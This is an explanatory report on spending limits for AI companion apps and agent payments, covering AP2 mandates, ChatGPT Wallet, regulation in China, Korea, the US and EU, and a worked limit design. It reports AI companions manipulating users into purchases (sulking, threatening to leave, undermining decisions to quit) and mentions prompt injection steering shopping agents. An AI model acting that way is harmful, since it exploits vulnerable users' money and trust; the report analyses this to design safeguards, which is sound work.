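For now, OpenAI has kept a pause before each purchase so that the user can approve it. On 13 November it launched a wallet for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States that lets their personal agents, called dots, pay by card. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agents have no access to the card details and every purchase requires a security check. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that users review the items and the total, choose a card and approve the purchase, for instance with a fingerprint. OpenAI expects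 users to be able to delegate more over time.

Shoppers may be less interested in delegated purchases than companies hope. An earlier OpenAI feature let people pay retailers inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI and the retailers turned to other approaches after weak results, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026). That is a reason to be cautious about the forecast that agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion in transactions by 2030, which the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) repeats.

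### One purchase, step by step

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open set of rules for purchases by AI agents. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for its passwordless sign-in standards. AP2 relies on payment mandates, which are recorded permissions covering what an agent may buy and for how much.

AP2 splits this permission into two documents. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount and the card, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Both start out "open", with conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find. The agent later adds "closed" versions for a specific order.

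Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a coat for up to $200 and then leaves. The steps below follow AP2's *Flow Examples*, and the amounts and times come from a sample in AP2's *Payment Mandate*.

1. The agent repeats back what it understands the user to want and drafts the two open mandates.
2. The user reads them on an approval screen and confirms with a fingerprint or a similar check. The software behind the screen then signs them. The payment mandate allows up to $200 at one named merchant and expires after an hour.
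3. The agent finds a coat. The merchant draws up an order for $199 and signs it, so nobody can change the price unnoticed.
4. The agent creates closed mandates for this order and signs them with its own digital key. In the sample, it signs the payment mandate 13 seconds after the user's approval.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the user's card, checks the amount and the merchant against the user's conditions. If they match, it issues a token for this payment.
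6. The merchant checks the order against the checkout mandate and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that order.
7. The merchant and the processor send back signed receipts.

If the merchant isn't sure what the user wanted, it can require the user to return and approve the exact order. If someone later disputes the purchase, the mandates and receipts show what the user approved and what each company saw. AP2 leaves the rules for settling the dispute to others.

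AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or elsewhere tricks an AI model into following someone else's instructions. It therefore treats every language model as a potential attacker. Ordinary software must carry out all the checks, and no language model may run the approval screen. If a dishonest website fools the agent in the example, the user should lose at most $200.

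That maximum holds only if the agent doesn't use the same mandate twice. AP2 forbids this, but it allows rather than requires payment companies to reject overlapping purchases. A cautiously designed wallet would reject them anyway.

### How far each cap reaches

A cap in AP2 can cover more than one purchase. In a single mandate, the user can let an agent buy repeatedly, choose how often it may do so, list the allowed merchants and set a total budget. Choosing "monthly" lets the agent use the mandate once a month, but the budget does not reset each month. It covers everything the agent buys until the mandate ends.

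A user who wants a $40 monthly budget could instead approve a mandate that allows purchases at any time, has a total budget of $40 and expires at the end of the month. But the budget applies only to purchases under that mandate, so if the user approves a second $40 mandate on the 20th, the agent can spend $80 that month.

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe use a narrower permission. A sample in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* shows a one-time allowance of up to $100 for one order at one merchant, with an expiry date. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a similar token, with a maximum that the agent sets to match the order total. This cap prevents the merchant from charging more than the agreed price but doesn't limit the size of the order, because a $300 order comes with a $300 cap. Stripe's pre-release code also has a field for a cap that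 resets at regular intervals, which could support a monthly limit at one seller.

The card networks have published fewer details. Visa (2026) announced in June that its payments through OpenAI's products would follow user controls "such as spending limits, merchant categories or required approvals". In the announcement, Visa doesn't say whether a spending limit would cover one purchase or a month, or how quickly someone could raise it. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that the two companies didn't yet know exactly what the service would look like for users. Merchant category controls would not help much with companion apps, since no payment code identifies them.

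| System | What the cap covers | Who can raise it | When a higher cap takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | One purchase, or all purchases under one mandate | The user, by approving another mandate | At once, unless the new mandate sets a later date |
| OpenAI and Stripe's tokens | One order at one merchant | The agent, which sets a new cap for each order | At once |
| ChatGPT Wallet | One purchase, whose total the user approves | The user, by approving a larger purchase | At once |
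| Visa's scheme with OpenAI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International are also working on compatible rules for purchases by agents, according to McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, has released a draft framework for these purchases. It would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer had authorised the agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). The companies don't routinely share this information today. Sharing it would help them catch an agent that exceeds its instructions, but they still couldn't tell that the user had planned to spend less.

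### What shopping agents choose

A cap limits the cost of a bad choice but doesn't improve the choice. AP2's designers accept this, and describe the cap as a way to limit the damage when an agent picks a poor product. Researchers have found that agents' choices depend on things their users might not care about.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) used randomised experiments to measure how AI models respond to a product's price, rating, reviews, position on the page and whether it is sponsored. Ordinary sales data can't show which feature an agent responded to, because popular products usually have both better reviews and better positions. The experiments found that different models gave the same products very different market shares, so two people who give the same instruction to different agents may end up with different products. The researchers also expect sellers to use AI to adapt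 their listings to the agents that do the buying.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which reports another set of consumer choice experiments, similarly concluded that agents' choices are "easily bent by superficial cues and brittle heuristics". A seller who learned which cues work could steer agents towards a worse or more expensive product still under the cap.

*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) bears more directly on whether an agent will decide against buying. The researchers had AI agents play customers shopping with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and compared them with human participants. In 80 sessions, the agents were shopping for pleasure and could decide not to buy, but they still put a product in the cart in 76 (95%). An agent and a human chose exactly the same product in only 1.3% of cases.

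Both figures are less striking than they look. A large shop sells so many similar products that two people might rarely choose the same one either. Putting something in a cart is also not the same as paying for it, and an agent told to play a customer may assume that it should buy something. But the agents also gave more uniformly positive accounts of the shopping than people did. An agent like this would be a poor judge of whether its user will regret a purchase, so a companion app shouldn't rely on the agent's judgement in place of a limit.

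These three studies date from 2025, and the best models have improved a great deal since then. Newer agents may resist superficial cues better, but they still could not know about a monthly plan the user never mentioned.

### A valid mandate and a broken plan

A payment mandate protects users from an agent that exceeds its instructions, but users can still break their own spending plans through an agent that follows instructions perfectly. Pre-commitment protects them from giving instructions they will later regret.

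Suppose a user decides on the first of the month to spend at most $40 on their AI companion, including gifts. By the 20th they have spent $32 on a subscription and in-app currency. Late that night, the companion, which can make purchases, says it has found a bracelet that would remind the user of their relationship. It drafts a mandate for up to $30 at one jeweller, valid for an hour. The user approves it with a fingerprint, and the companion buys the bracelet for $29.

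| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did the user approve the mandate? | Yes |
| Is the price within the $30 cap? | Yes, at $29 |
| Is this the right jeweller, and is the mandate still valid? | Yes |
| Does the order match what the user approved? | Yes |
| Is the month's total within the user's $40 plan? | No, the total is $61 |

AP2 requires a check on every row except the last, because the mandate doesn't include the user's plan. The records could even weaken a user's claim for a refund, since they would prove that the user approved the purchase. They wouldn't show how the character brought up the bracelet, because AP2 is designed to keep the user's conversations private. This rule is sensible, but it leaves the evidence of any pressure with the companion company.

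A spending limit in the companion app might miss this purchase because the money goes to a jeweller. A bank that limits spending by type of business would see only a jewellery purchase. The wallet has more information, because AP2 requires the mandate to contain the agent's digital key when an agent buys without the user present. A wallet could use that key to add up everything the companion's agent buys, from any merchant. If the user also paid for the subscription and currency through the same wallet, the wallet could calculate the $61 total and refuse the payment.

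The wallet could also make the user wait 24 hours for a higher limit. AP2 already has an optional field for the earliest date a payment may go through. For any purchase above the limit, a wallet could require this date to be the next day and ask the user to confirm again then. The user could still get around the limit by opening a second wallet.

Mandates for repeated purchases could increase how much a user spends because of one bad night. If the user had approved a $30 gift every month for a year, they would have authorised $360 with one fingerprint. AP2's documentation recommends keeping mandates as short as the task allows and notifying users even when the agent acts alone. Both measures would help, but both are optional. A wallet with a monthly limit could also restrict the later gifts if it counted each one against that month's limit.

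### When one company runs every check

AP2's checks are most convincing when different companies carry them out, but a single company may play several or all of the roles. A companion app could run the agent, the approval screen and the wallet, and also sell the gift. It would have to follow the rules for each role, but it would be vouching that the user had agreed to a sale it profits from.

The agent also drafts the mandate, so it can propose the cap. The gambling trials suggest that people set higher limits when they see high suggested amounts, and a companion that proposes $100 for gifts might have the same effect. The ban on language models behind the approval screen prevents the character from pleading with the user there. It would probably still allow a fixed picture of the character looking hopeful, and Replika already shows the user's avatar on its subscription pages. A separate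 wallet with a plain approval screen and an empty box for the amount would avoid these problems.

Some people use ChatGPT as a companion, and it can now buy from other businesses for its users. OpenAI presents the wallet as a shopping tool, and so far only Pro subscribers in the United States can use it. The five dedicated companion apps in the 2025 audit sold subscriptions and in-app currency, which users bought themselves.

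An agent could also buy more of the service it belongs to. Axios reports that OpenAI's coding agents might eventually buy extra computing for themselves within limits set by the user. Similarly, a companion character could buy more messages whenever the free ones run out, so the conversation never stops for a payment. A monthly amount approved by the user in advance could work like an ordinary budget. But if the user could raise it by telling the character to carry on, it would not limit spending in the conversations where they needed a limit.

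## China and other jurisdictions: legal controls on spending in games and companion AI

China has unusually detailed rules for companion AI, but they don't limit how much adults can spend. Its video game rules are stricter on children's spending, which they cap at a fixed monthly amount. In December 2023 the government also proposed spending limits for adult players, but it removed the proposal from its website a month later.

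### Monthly caps for children who play games

In 2019 China's publishing regulator ordered online game companies to cap minors' spending by age. Kuhns (2019), in *Clarifications on “Notice on Preventing Minors from Addiction to Online Games”*, translates an interview in which the regulator explained the amounts:

| Age | Most per payment | Most per month |
|---|---|---|
| Under 8 | No payments | No payments |
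| 8 to 15 | 50 yuan | 200 yuan (about $28) |
| 16 and 17 | 100 yuan | 400 yuan (about $57) |

The age bands draw on Chinese civil law, which gives children more power to make legal decisions as they get older. The regulator set the amounts mainly from surveys of what parents were willing to let their children spend, and also considered what children were already paying. The caps therefore reflect what parents found acceptable, which may be well above or below the point where spending becomes harmful.

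The limit on single payments adds some friction. A 14-year-old who wants to spend the full 200 yuan has to make at least four payments and could stop after any of them.

Each cap covers only one company, which leaves the same gap as the Dutch gambling thresholds. A 14-year-old who plays games from five companies can spend 1,000 yuan a month. The regulator planned to have platforms share data on each child's total playing time but did not mention payment data.

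The caps also depend on knowing which players are children. The regulator acknowledged that many minors had registered with a parent's phone number or WeChat account, and it required all players to register with valid identity details. Children can still get around this requirement by using an adult's ID or phone number, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships*. Adults have no cap, so a child registered as an adult can spend past the limits for minors.

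In August 2021 the State Administration of Press, Publication, Radio and Television (2021) tightened the limits on playing time. Its notice overrides the 2019 rules only where the two conflict, so the spending caps presumably still apply.

The best evidence on China's restrictions concerns limits on playing time rather than spending, and it is discouraging. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, David Zendle and colleagues analysed more than 7 billion hours of play from over 2 billion Chinese accounts. They found no fall in heavy play after the 2019 time limits, and accounts were 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in any given week afterwards. But the data didn't show players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a fall among minors. The Korea Times (2021) reported that South Korea's parliamentary research service found no long-term effect from a night-time gaming curfew for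 children.

A spending cap may be easier to enforce than a time limit, because to spend money a child needs a way to pay as well as an account. Records from payment companies could show whether spending by minors fell after 2019, or whether more of it went through their parents' accounts.

South Korean families can also cancel a game payment that a minor made without a parent's consent and get the money back, according to Asia Business Daily's *Game Usage and Adolescent Protection*. This gives companies a reason to check ages, since they risk losing the money. It also helps a child who has overspent with several companies, but only if somebody notices the payments.

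### Limits for adult players

A 2023 Chinese proposal would have required online games to limit how much players of any age could add to their accounts. Caixin's *China Drafts Rules to Tighten Limits on Monetization for Online Games* (2023) reported that games would also have had to show pop-up alerts about "irrational consumption behaviors".

Tencent, one of China's two largest game publishers, lost over $40 billion in value as investors reacted to the draft (Lim, *Shares in Tencent and NetEase plunge after Beijing surprises investors*, 2023). The regulator removed the draft on 23 January 2024, just after the consultation closed, and gave no immediate explanation (Esports Legal News, *China's Regulatory Rollercoaster in the Gaming Industry*, 2024).

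The fall in share prices suggests that investors expected the rules to cost games companies money, which would make sense if a few heavy spenders provide much of the revenue. But the draft also banned random prize draws for minors, so the fall can't be attributed to the spending limits alone.

South Korea has had spending caps for adults for much longer. In 2019 it ended a general cap of 500,000 won a month on PC online games but kept a separate one for "web board games", which imitate betting on poker, sports results or hwatu, a Korean card game. The government introduced this cap in 2014 to stop people from illegally exchanging game money for cash, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ban on Using 'Arcade Tokttaki' That Promotes Gambling Addiction*. It allowed 50,000 won for a single use and 500,000 won a month.

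The monthly cap rose to 700,000 won in 2022 and to 1,000,000 won (about $700) in January 2026, according to DigitalToday. The two increases doubled the cap in about four years, much faster than prices rose. The government must review the cap every two years, which gives the industry a regular chance to ask for an increase.

*Proposed Amendment to the Enforcement Decree of the Game Industry Promotion Act* (2025), by the Korean law firm Yoon & Yang, welcomes the latest increase and argues that laws almost never limit how much adults can spend on goods and services. Such limits are less unusual in gambling, as in Germany and Norway, and web board games closely resemble gambling. The Korean cap is therefore a reasonable precedent for limiting paid random draws in a companion app, but a weaker one for limiting gifts or extra messages.

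### Loot boxes and problem gambling

Researchers have connected loot boxes with gambling more often than any other part of game spending. In 2018 Zendle and Paul Cairns surveyed 7,422 gamers and found that those with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. A 2021 meta-analysis by Garea and colleagues combined 15 studies and found a correlation of about 0.26 between loot box spending and symptoms of problem gambling, which means that one measure accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the other. The correlation also doesn't show whether loot boxes lead people into gambling, people with gambling problems are drawn to loot boxes, or impulsive people do more of both. In companion AI, this research applies mainly to the random draws that Linky sells.

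### What China's companion rules say about money

China's Interim Measures for companion AI took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude services such as customer service bots and work assistants, unless these involve such interaction. The Measures probably don't apply to providers outside China, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). In the full text, available in Japanese as City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), only one of the 32 articles mentions restricting payments, and it concerns minors.

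Article 8 bans providers from using psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. It also bans pandering to users in ways that make them dependent and damage their real relationships. These bans could cover a character that sulks until the user buys it a gift. But to enforce the ban on manipulation, a regulator would have to show that the character manipulated the user, that the purchase was unreasonable and that it did harm. One small gift would hardly meet this test and a hundred might, but the Measures set no threshold. A spending limit avoids these questions because it applies whatever the reason for the purchase.

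If a provider discovers that a user faces or has suffered a major loss of property, Article 13 requires it to intervene, for example by offering help, and to promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The same duty applies when a user is clearly at risk of suicide or self-harm. The article doesn't say how large the loss must be or whether money spent in the app counts. The drafters may have been thinking mainly of users who mention a fraud or a bad investment.

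If Article 13 does cover spending in the app, the required response could itself do harm. Suppose a woman spends 30,000 yuan in a month on her AI boyfriend, and the company phones her mother, whom she named as her emergency contact. Her mother may then learn about the relationship and the money. A user who feared a call to her family might give a false contact or move to an app that checks less carefully. Norsk Tipping's callers, by contrast, spoke to the gamblers themselves and let them decide what to do.

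Article 14 forbids virtual partners and relatives for minors. Providers of other companion services need a parent's consent for children under 14. Providers must also offer a minors' mode that lets guardians monitor how a child uses the service, block particular characters and restrict payments. The article doesn't set a spending limit, so each guardian has to choose one.

Few parents may set a limit, judging by how few gamblers set voluntary ones, although parents may be readier to restrict a child than themselves. A default limit would also protect children whose parents never open the settings. China could use its existing caps for games as the default, so a 14-year-old's account would start at 200 yuan a month.

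Article 18 requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. When a provider sees signs of excessive dependence, it must also state prominently that the content comes from AI. Neither message has to mention money. A user who spends 500 yuan on messages in ten minutes would get no reminder. In the Danish gambling trial, even hourly summaries did not clearly reduce betting.

Article 19 requires providers to let users leave easily. When users ask to leave on screen, by voice or by typing a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and must not prolong the conversation to keep them. This seems to forbid the "one more thing" reply from De Freitas's experiments, though a company might argue that an ordinary goodbye is not a request to close the service. The article doesn't mention cancelling a subscription, which could matter more to someone trying to stop spending.

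Providers must file a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover users' ages and how long they use the service, but not how much they pay. Regulators could add spending with little extra work, since companies already have the records. This would give regulators the figures they need to set a spending limit.

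The fines in Article 30 are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can issue a warning, order corrections and suspend new registrations. If a provider refuses to comply or the violation is serious, the authorities can shut down the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The range rises to 100,000–200,000 yuan (about $15,000–$30,000) only when a violation endangers life and health and causes actual harm, so financial harm alone doesn't trigger the higher fines.

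A company that manipulated 500 users into spending an extra 200 yuan each would earn enough to pay the largest ordinary fine. Losing the whole service would cost far more, so companies have much more reason to fear a shutdown than a fine.

China's payment controls for companion AI apply only to users under 18. For adults, the Measures set no spending limit and do not require providers to offer one. A forecast cited by Just Security puts people aged 18 to 24 at about 65% of China's companion market. Norway and the Netherlands set lower gambling thresholds for most of this age group than for older adults.

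Two Chinese legal scholars, Dong and Wang (2026), think the special protections cover too few people. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, they criticise the Measures for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups and propose considering mental state as well. This could extend the protections to adults in crisis, but providers would presumably have to monitor users' conversations to identify them.

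### How companies and users reacted

China's largest AI companies responded by removing companions. Tencent closed the user-made characters in its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance and Alibaba then announced that they would do the same in Doubao and Qwen (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). In March, Doubao had about 345 million monthly users and Qwen about 166 million, though many presumably used them only as ordinary assistants.

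The Measures did not ban companions for adults, but Just Security points out that they don't clearly define "sustained emotional interaction" and largely leave providers to decide what counts. Removing the characters may have been the simplest way for the provider of a general assistant to avoid making that decision.

ByteDance gave Doubao's users until 15 October to move their characters to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, built for chatting with characters. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy says only that the company "may" verify ages. Unless a user says they are under 18, the minors' mode usually stays off until they or a guardian turn it on. That mode offers only four characters, all tutors or homework helpers.

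Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) links the government's concern about children to a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI and not to real people. The survey does not show whether AI caused this preference, and children who already found it hard to talk to people may have been more drawn to chatbots.

Many adult users were distressed by the closures. In ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), Li Linlin, a 24-year-old woman, said she had cried for days after losing an AI boyfriend she had exchanged about 700,000 words with. Other users deleted the apps in protest or urged people to complain to the authorities. Some uploaded their old chats to other apps to try to recreate their partners.

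At least one user paid for a replacement. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a woman surnamed Chen, who had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a Doubao character modelled on her ex-boyfriend. After the closure, she moved her data to Maoxiang and paid to create a new version on a third platform. It never felt the same, and she said she would "be very willing to pay" if Doubao restored the feature. But she had also become addicted, which made her cling to the past, so losing the character may eventually help her.

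Chen was attached to one character but still tried other apps. Journalists look for striking stories, so her case may not be typical. Smaller companion apps stayed open, and payment companies could check whether former Doubao and Qwen users spent more on these apps after July than before.

Someone who loses access to the character on reaching a spending limit might feel a shock similar to the one the closures caused, and might pay another company to escape it. Blocking new purchases while leaving the character and the old conversations available would be much gentler.

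### American state laws

American states have concentrated on suicide, children and making clear that the chatbot is not a person. Just Security describes four of their laws:

| State law | Main duties |
|---|---|
| New York, S3008C | Detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to a computer |
| California, SB 243 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI where a reasonable person might think otherwise, and have safeguards against suicide and self-harm content. For known minors, show break reminders every three hours and protect against sexually explicit content |
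| Oregon, SB 1546, and Washington, HB 2225 (both from 1 January 2027) | Protect users from suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation. For minors only, avoid certain manipulative tactics, such as reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment |

None of the four sets a limit on how much a user can spend. But the tactics that Oregon and Washington restrict overlap with the ways companion apps sell. A ban on reward loops might cover the daily free currency in Replika, Linky and Paradot, and a ban on simulated abandonment might cover a character that threatens to leave unless the user pays.

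The bill behind Washington's law addressed such purchases more directly. Its list of manipulative tactics included asking minors for gifts or in-app purchases as though the relationship depended on them. A rule like this restricts how a character can ask for purchases, but it doesn't cap spending. A 16-year-old could still spend any amount on outfits from an ordinary shop page, and a character could still make the same appeal to a lonely 19-year-old.

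Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares a draft of China's Measures with the New York and California laws. Xin argues that American law treats AI as a neutral tool, lets users decide what kind of relationship they want with it and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while Chinese law starts from the idea that people in these relationships are vulnerable. This fairly describes the rules on emotional dependence, but the two countries differ much less on spending, because both let adults set their own budgets.

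American consumer law already restricts some sales techniques. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, would pay $245 million over designs that led players to make purchases they didn't intend. Similar designs in a companion app could lead to a similar case, but the precedent offers little help to someone who deliberately buys a gift at midnight and regrets it in the morning.

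In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they evaluate the safety of their chatbots as companions. Nearly a year later, Just Security found that the inquiry had not led to a rule, a settlement or an enforcement action.

### European rules

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companion and chatbot providers to disclose that their products are not human, according to Duball in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. The Act also bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques to push people into decisions they would not otherwise have made, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm, including financial harm. A company that breaks this ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is far more than China's maximum. But few single purchases in a companion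 app would do significant harm, so a regulator would probably need evidence of large or repeated losses.

European consumer law applies to smaller purchases too. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders from telling consumers that their own job or livelihood will be in danger if the consumer doesn't buy. A character that says it will disappear unless the user subscribes makes much the same appeal, but it has no job to lose, so a regulator would probably have to use the directive's general ban on undue influence.

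In March 2025, the EU's network of consumer authorities published principles for virtual currencies in games. Under these principles, sellers should show prices in real money and should not make players buy more currency than they need for a purchase. If they applied to companion apps, the app in the earlier example would have to show the price of the 300-coin outfit in dollars and let the user buy exactly 300 coins.

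The European Commission has also been working on a Digital Fairness Act. The Commission consulted in 2025 on manipulative interfaces, addictive design and purchases in games, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026 in its work programme.

EU law generally gives customers 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase, and since June 2026 sellers have had to provide a simple online function for doing so. If a companion's agent buys its user a bracelet, the user should normally be able to return it, just as if they had ordered it themselves. But customers can lose this right for digital content once delivery begins, if they agreed to that when they paid. It would therefore be much harder to get a refund for extra messages bought and used during the same conversation.

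## A spending limit for a companion app, worked through

China's companion AI rules, the American state laws and the EU's AI Act set no spending limit for adults. A company or regulator that wanted one would have to base it mainly on gambling research, only some of which applies to people who pay for a companion chatbot.

### What carries over from gambling

Companion users, like gamblers, can spend money while upset or excited, and many pay in a virtual currency that hides the price. Companion companies can also read why a customer is unhappy, whereas gambling companies see deposits and bets. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes Seewa AI, a small site whose developer, Noé Campo, could read every conversation even though the site told users their chats were private. He had also built a system that emails users after several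 days of silence with a message based on their last conversation. One sample read, "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

A few users may provide most of a companion app's revenue, as in gambling. The nearest evidence comes from video games. *Heavy spenders in digital games* (Meschik, Hammer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,308 Austrian pupils aged 10 to 19, of whom 818 had spent money inside games in the past year. The top 10% of spenders accounted for 61.4% of the total, compared with 52.2% for the top 10% of losing customers at Norsk Tipping. These heavy spenders showed signs of gaming or gambling disorder more often than other buyers, but their families were not noticeably richer. Pupils' estimates of a year's spending are rough, and subscriptions probably spread companion spending more evenly. For companion apps, the Bureau has a similar figure only for time. The developer of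 OpenCharacter said that its average user spent about 30 minutes a day on the platform, and the top 1% spent three to four hours.

The differences from gambling make some of the evidence less useful:

| Difference | Gambling evidence it weakens |
|---|---|
| Users have no winnings to chase | Risk scores, which rely partly on signs of chasing losses |
| Users get a service for their money | Thresholds for harmful spending |
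| A subscription often fixes the cost | Figures on how unevenly customers spend, and alerts for people who have lost track |
| The product talks back | Reports that most players stop when they reach a limit |
| Losing contact can cause distress | Evidence that customers tolerate binding limits |

Companion apps pay no winnings, and this difference from gambling probably has the most effect on the size of the overspending problem. A gambler who has lost £200 can hope to win it back with another bet. Companion users have no such reason to keep buying gifts, so their spending should get out of hand less often, and a limit would prevent fewer nights of disastrous spending than a gambling limit does.

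Gambling research on how people choose limits should carry over best to a companion app, because filling in a settings page has little to do with betting. Few people set a limit when they can ignore the invitation, high suggested amounts lead them to choose higher limits, and many keep the amount they start with.

### One month with a $30 limit

Suppose a user of a companion app decides to spend at most $30 a month.

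| Date | What the user does | Amount counted | Month's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Renews the subscription | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 9th | Buys a pack of coins | $9.99 | $29.99 |
| 14th | Uses some of the coins on an outfit | None | $29.99 |
| 20th, 11 pm | Tries to buy a $4.99 gift | None, because the app refuses the sale | $29.99 |
| 20th, 11.05 pm | Asks to raise the limit to $35 | None | $29.99 |

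The gift would have brought the total to $34.98. The outfit adds nothing because the coins counted toward the limit when the user bought them. If coins counted only when the user spent them, someone could buy $100 worth in one night without reaching the limit.

A user who bought three coin packs before the subscription renewed would already have spent $29.97. The app would then have to refuse the renewal, and the user might lose features of the relationship they care about. To prevent this, the app should set aside the $20 for the subscription at the start of each month and leave $10 for everything else.

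Longer commitments complicate this. Apple's *What's new in App Store* describes subscriptions with monthly payments and a 12-month commitment, which developers can offer in most countries outside the United States. Someone who signs up at $20 a month has committed to paying $240, and lowering their limit to $10 in the third month doesn't cancel the remaining payments. Before the user agrees, the app should show the total and how much of each month's limit the monthly payment will use.

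A reduction in the limit applies immediately. If it leaves too little for the next renewal of an ordinary subscription, the app should offer to cancel the subscription in the same step.

A user who wants to raise the limit has to wait. Gambling researchers recommend a delay of at least 24 hours, but exactly 24 hours is awkward for someone who talks to a companion every night. A request made at 11 pm on the 20th would come up for confirmation at 11 pm on the 21st, quite possibly during another conversation. A 36-hour delay would move the confirmation to 11 am on the 22nd. The app could ask for confirmation by email and drop the request if the user hasn't answered by that evening.

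Purchases by the companion's agent also count toward the limit, including those from other shops. Otherwise a user who had reached the limit could still spend more by approving a payment mandate for a bracelet.

When a user reaches the limit, the app stops selling to them but lets the conversation continue. This is harder for an app that charges for messages. Seewa AI gives non-paying users 10 free messages a day and sells subscriptions for $12.49 and $24.99 a month. If it gave unlimited messages to everyone who had reached their limit, users could set a limit of zero and get them for free. It could instead let users keep the free allowance and anything they had already paid for, and add a few messages so that a quarrel doesn't stop halfway. On HereHaven, another small platform, a spending limit would never cut off a conversation, because everyone gets unlimited messages and the platform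 charges for longer replies and extra chats.

These choices do not all have the same support:

| Choice | Basis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The limit blocks purchases | Supported by gambling evidence | Alerts have rarely reduced spending, while a binding cap held down losses on Norway's terminals |
| The settings page suggests no high amounts | Supported by gambling evidence | People choose lower limits, though trials haven't shown that they then spend less |
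| Increases wait 36 hours | Inferred | A delay separates the decision from the conversation, but the best length is unknown |
| Coins count when bought | Inferred | The money leaves the user's account at that point |
| The app sets aside money for renewals | Inferred | A refused renewal could cause distress |
| Agent purchases count | Inferred | They come out of the same budget |
| Reductions apply at once | Value judgement | Users should be free to spend less whenever they like |
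| The conversation stays open | Value judgement | Avoiding distress matters more than any extra saving from cutting contact |

### Keeping the character out of the decision

A company loses a sale each time its spending limit blocks a purchase, and the app's character can push back against the limit in conversation. When the app refuses the $4.99 gift, the character could say how much it had been looking forward to receiving it. The user might then ask for a higher limit, or buy the gift on a website that the limit doesn't cover.

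An instruction to the character not to discuss money might fail. One woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* told her companion that she disliked how it turned every topic towards sex. They argued, but the companion kept doing it. A character can also weaken a decision without mentioning money. Another woman, who had decided to delete her app after an exam, said her companion's farewell "made me second-guess everything".

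A safer design has ordinary software refuse the purchase and gives the language model no record of the limit, the refusal or the request for an increase. Users may still mention the limit to the character, so the company could train the character to accept it and change the subject, then test this by having people pose as users who have just reached their limit.

The settings page needs similar protection. Apple has announced Retention Messaging, which lets developers show a message, an image and a special offer to subscribers who are about to cancel. Apple says this adds no friction to cancelling, but the developer supplies the image, so a companion company might choose a sad-looking character. The page for changing a limit should have a box for the amount and no pictures or offers.

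A regulator could ask each company how many users reach their limit, how many request an increase within an hour, and how many later confirm it. If one app received far more requests than similar apps, the regulator could have its own testers use the app and see what the characters say when they reach the limit, without having to read customers' conversations.

### Who should hold the limit

| Holder | What it can count | Main gap | Interest in higher spending |
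|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Everything the user buys from that company | Other companies' apps | High |
| App store | Purchases through the store's payment system | Websites and other payment systems | Some, through commission |
| Bank | All payments from one account | It can't tell which payments are for companion apps | Little |
| Shared register | Purchases from every company that reports to it | Companies that don't report | None, if a public body runs it |

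Google and Apple could apply a limit across many companion apps, but their current controls don't do this for adults. Google lets customers set a monthly budget in its Play Store and sends them a message with each purchase once they are close to or over it, but budgets "don't prohibit transactions when you exceed your budget". Google already adds up the spending, so it would only have to add an option to refuse payments over the budget.

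Apple describes stricter but less flexible controls. Customers can block in-app purchases completely or require a password for them, but they can't set a monthly limit. Blocking all purchases would also stop the $9.99 coin pack that fits the user's plan. For children, Apple (2026) offers Ask to Buy, which lets parents approve or refuse each purchase. Its new Time Allowances limit children's time in games, entertainment and social media apps, but don't limit spending.

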